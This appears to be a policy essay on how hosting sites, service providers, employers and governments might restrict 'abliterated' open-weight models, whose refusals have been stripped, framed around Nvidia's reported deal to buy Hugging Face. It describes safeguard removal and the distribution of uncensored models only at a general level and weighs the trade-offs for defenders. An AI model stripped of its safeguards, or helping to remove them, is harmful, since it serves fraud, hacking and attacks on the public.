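On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, as Nvidia's chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department's reported inquiries have so far been about competition, not about what Hugging Face hosts. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that its users won't need Nvidia's chips.

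The purchase could loosen or tighten moderation. Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the site permissive, because it sells the graphics cards that many people use to run models at home and publishes open-weight models of its own. But a company of its size is also easier for regulators to target and has more to lose from a scandal.

### Hiding models and checking identities

Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting sites to restrict access to altered models. CBS News described its proposal as a ban on such models in public repositories. Under the narrower wording quoted by The National, companies would keep altered models that fail an independent test out of search, recommendations and app stores, and "require verified identity for access to them". People who proved their identity would then still be able to download the models.

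Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the group's benchmark but said that some of the group's recommendations were "incompatible with open research" and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He did not say in his statement which recommendations he meant. He also said that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". His objection is stronger against a ban than against identity checks, because much of what is known about uncensored models comes from researchers who downloaded them, and most researchers could pass an identity check.

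Like Hugging Face, Tech Against Terrorism has an interest of its own, because it runs an independent benchmark and is asking governments and developers to fund such benchmarks.

Jernite is right that removing refusals can serve a good purpose. EdgeRunner's soldiers and the Swiss court researchers had sound reasons for it. Jernite's colleague Thomas Wolf, speaking in Helsinki about the July break-in at Hugging Face, accepted that features that help defenders can also help attackers, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

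The independent test is meant to address Jernite's objection by restricting only models that fail. But a model can fail Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark with a single answer, and all 13 altered models failed it. The Swiss court version of Llama probably would too. A test this strict would treat nearly every abliterated model the same, whatever its maker intended.

The rule about search and identity would also treat some models differently for no obvious reason. It covers only modified copies, though most of the unaltered models that the group ranked failed too. The group asks developers not to release new models that fail, but that does nothing about older failing models that are already online.

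A site would have to grade about 18 million answers to test all 29,000 repositories that advertise uncensored models with 627 requests each. It could grade far fewer by testing only the original models and applying the results to their copies, since many uploaders record which model theirs came from. Uploaders might stop recording this if it got their copies hidden.

The strongest practical objection to removing a model is that copies survive in other accounts, as *Uncensored Open-weight Models* argues. Identity checks have the same weakness, because one verified person can download a model and republish it on a site that doesn't require names.

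Image models that imitate real people have already moved from one hosting site to another after a ban. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on such models under pressure from payment processors. Users organized to save them, and more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had warned its users before the models came down, which made them easier to save. The larger problem was that an even bigger site was willing to host them. If Hugging Face had applied a similar rule at the same time, users would have had to move the models somewhere less prominent.

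That would matter because how many people use a model seems to depend heavily on how easy it is to find and install. Removing altered models from search results and from libraries such as Ollama's could therefore reduce casual use, even if every file remained available somewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but that distributing the models to everyone is another matter.

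So the narrower proposal is better than the ban if the aim is to keep the models away from impulsive or unskilled people. It wouldn't stop a capable group, and it would also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as readers of adult fiction who don't want their names on a list. Hiding the models while leaving direct links open would avoid most of that burden and keep much of the benefit. Identity checks make more sense for the strongest models, which few people can run at home anyway.

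Hugging Face already lets uploaders require users to accept conditions before downloading a model, and Stokel-Walker found one of the altered GLM-5.3 models behind such a screen. Accepting conditions doesn't prove a user's identity, but a site with this feature could add stricter checks.

Even people who understand the technique well are undecided. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

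### Companies that run altered models

A company that runs a model for its customers can control how they use it, which a hosting site cannot. The company can block a subject, close an account or shut the service down. These companies also matter more as the strongest open-weight models become too large to run on home computers.

For now, companies such as Abliteration.ai mostly set their own limits. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues that they should check customers who run stripped models at scale, in proportion to the risk. Banks and sellers of dangerous chemicals already do something similar. A government could require such checks without restricting open weights, and researchers could still run smaller models privately.

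Payment companies could also apply pressure, as they did to Civitai. Most of the uncensored web services confirmed by Lin and colleagues charge their customers, so losing card payments would hurt them. Such pressure works quickly, but it leaves decisions about lawful speech to companies that have no duty to explain them. A service can also switch to cryptocurrency.

Two gaps would remain. A service can move to a country with looser rules. A customer can also rent a computer from a cloud company and load an altered model onto it. The cloud company would know who was paying but wouldn't normally see the requests sent to the model.

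### Users and organizations

Most of the serious harms a user could do with an uncensored model, such as fraud, hacking and attacks, are already crimes. In Britain, keeping a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist can also be an offense if the person has no reasonable excuse, so someone may break the law just by saving a model's bomb instructions. The weakness is detection, because nobody is alerted when a person misuses a privately run model.

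Employers can see more of how their staff use AI models than the police can. The law firm Akerman responded to the FT's article by advising organizations to find out which of their systems use open-weight models, prevent staff from changing the weights without permission, and look for AI tools that employees use without approval. Akerman treats these controls, rather than the model's trained refusals, as an organization's main protection. The advice is sensible for a company that runs its own models, but it doesn't protect against an outsider with an altered model. Akerman also sells legal services, so it has reason to stress the risk.

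Governments can also prepare for the harm these models could cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which doesn't recommend particular laws, lists building society's resilience among the ways to manage AI risks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening cyber defenses. It says that open-weight models bring significant benefits to research and business, especially for people with fewer resources, but that developers can't recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent or trace.

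Measures like these work the same way whether the attacker used an intact model, an altered one or no model at all. A DNA supplier that checks its customers can refuse a dangerous order without knowing where the buyer got the idea, and fixing a software flaw stops attacks that rely on it, whichever model wrote them. These measures are much less useful against harms that need neither a supplier nor a software flaw, such as propaganda, harassment and abuse stories.
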